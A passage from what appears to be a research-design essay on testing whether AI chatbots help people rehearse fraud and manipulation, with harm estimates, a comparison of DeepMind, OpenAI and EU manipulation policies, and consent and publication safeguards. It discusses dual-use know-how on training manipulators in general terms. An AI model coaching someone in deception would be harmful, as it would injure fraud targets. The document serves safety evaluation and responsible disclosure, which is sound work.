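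| Half as many offenders again | 1,500 | 200 | 1% | 3,000 |
| Automation, with half the success rate | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10,000 |

The trial's rise from 20% to 25% is an increase of a quarter. If the same proportional gain applied to fraud, it would add 500 victims, as the second row shows. Automation would add 8,000 by reaching more people.

Practice also takes time. An offender who spends a tenth of every working week rehearsing has 10% fewer conversations with targets, so his success rate has to rise by 11% for him to succeed with as many targets as before. A few evenings of practice at the beginning would take much less of his time.

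Reaching more people with a chatbot doesn't help an offender who is after one particular person. In that case, raising the success rate by a quarter raises the expected harm by a quarter.

The calculation depends heavily on how the trial's result carries over to a setting where success is rarer. If practice raises any success rate by a quarter, 1% becomes 1.25%. If it adds 5 percentage points, 1% becomes 6%, and the 1,000 offenders have 12,000 victims instead of 2,500. The proportional version seems more plausible, because most people who receive a fraudulent message never engage with it, and conversational skill can't help with someone who doesn't reply. Researchers could investigate this by testing persuaders on easy and hard requests and comparing the gains, though they would need larger samples where success rates are low.

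The trial also would not measure changes in the number of offenders. A practice partner might bring in people who had been too nervous or inarticulate to attempt fraud, and the third row shows that this could matter more than improving the skills of existing fraudsters.

### What companies and the EU measure

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists dangerous abilities that the company tests its models for. The September 2025 version added harmful manipulation, which concerns models that someone could misuse to substantially change the beliefs and behaviour of people who interact with the model in high-stakes settings. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and left it to other measures, such as usage rules and investigations of misuse.

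The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. The code, published in July 2025, includes harmful manipulation, mainly of large populations or important decision-makers, among the risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess.

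None of these versions includes a test of rehearsal. DeepMind's wording covers people who talk to the model, but the victim of someone who has rehearsed never talks to it. DeepMind's manipulation study, the basis for the results the company published for Gemini 3 Pro, tested automation, because it measured what happened when participants talked to Gemini. Its results can't be assumed to apply to rehearsal, since a model that persuades people by producing facts quickly might be a poor coach, while a weak persuader might be a good one if it gives clear feedback.

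Companies would find it hard to run such a trial before each release. According to METR, they typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned launch, and in the trial described here, the wait before the second round would alone take six weeks. METR suggests running large trials separately, perhaps twice a year, to check whether the quicker tests are reliable. If a trial then found a problem, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but not on one that people had already downloaded.

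### Consent, training and publication

Targets have to agree in advance to the possibility that the other party will mislead them, without learning when it will happen. They should also know what kinds of loss are possible and that they can stop at any time. A rehearsal trial would have to follow Akbulut and colleagues in ruling out real harm and using small stakes as an indicator of larger ones.

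Afterwards, the researchers need to tell targets what was false. In the DeepMind study, participants watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood it. In a rehearsal trial, the researchers could also let targets take back a donation, and could repay anyone who lost money through a lie. In workplace tests, they should not tell managers which employees gave away the code. Persuaders need a debriefing too, since some will have earned money by deceiving a stranger.

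If the training works, the trial will also have made several hundred people better at influencing others, a risk that most persuasion experiments don't create. Screening can't reliably identify participants who intend to misuse the skill. The researchers could reduce the risk by recruiting people who would learn it anyway, such as trainee fundraisers and security testers, and by having everyone practise only honest requests. The deception game would then test whether practising honest requests also makes people better at misleading others.

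This safer design may underestimate the effect of practice, because a determined fraudster would rehearse the fraud itself and might gain more. It also makes the participants less like real fraudsters. Studies of biological weapons have the same problem, since researchers can't recruit terrorists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that researchers must instead decide which characteristics matter most and look for those in their volunteers. For fraud, these might include fluency in the target's language, sales experience and willingness to lie for money. The trial could measure all three and check whether practice helps some people more than others, although comparing subgroups would again require a larger sample.

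A successful trial would produce a tested method of training manipulators. Researchers could publish the design, the success rates and their confidence intervals, but withhold the coach's instructions and the conversations labelled with their outcomes. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example conversations, along with measures calculated from the others. *Principles and Guidelines* treats data sharing and independent verification of the data as separate steps, so an auditor could rerun the analysis on conversations that are never made public.

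Researchers can keep too much secret. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that company reports often omit whether participants had a day or a week for a task. Publishing such details wouldn't help fraudsters, and readers need them to interpret the result.

Someone also has to decide what is too dangerous to release. Active Site had an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. Two of the trial's funders, including an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board. An AI company might likewise fund a rehearsal trial whose results could embarrass it. The researchers should therefore agree on the rules for withholding material before anyone sees the results, so that a funder can't cite safety as a reason to suppress a finding it dislikes.
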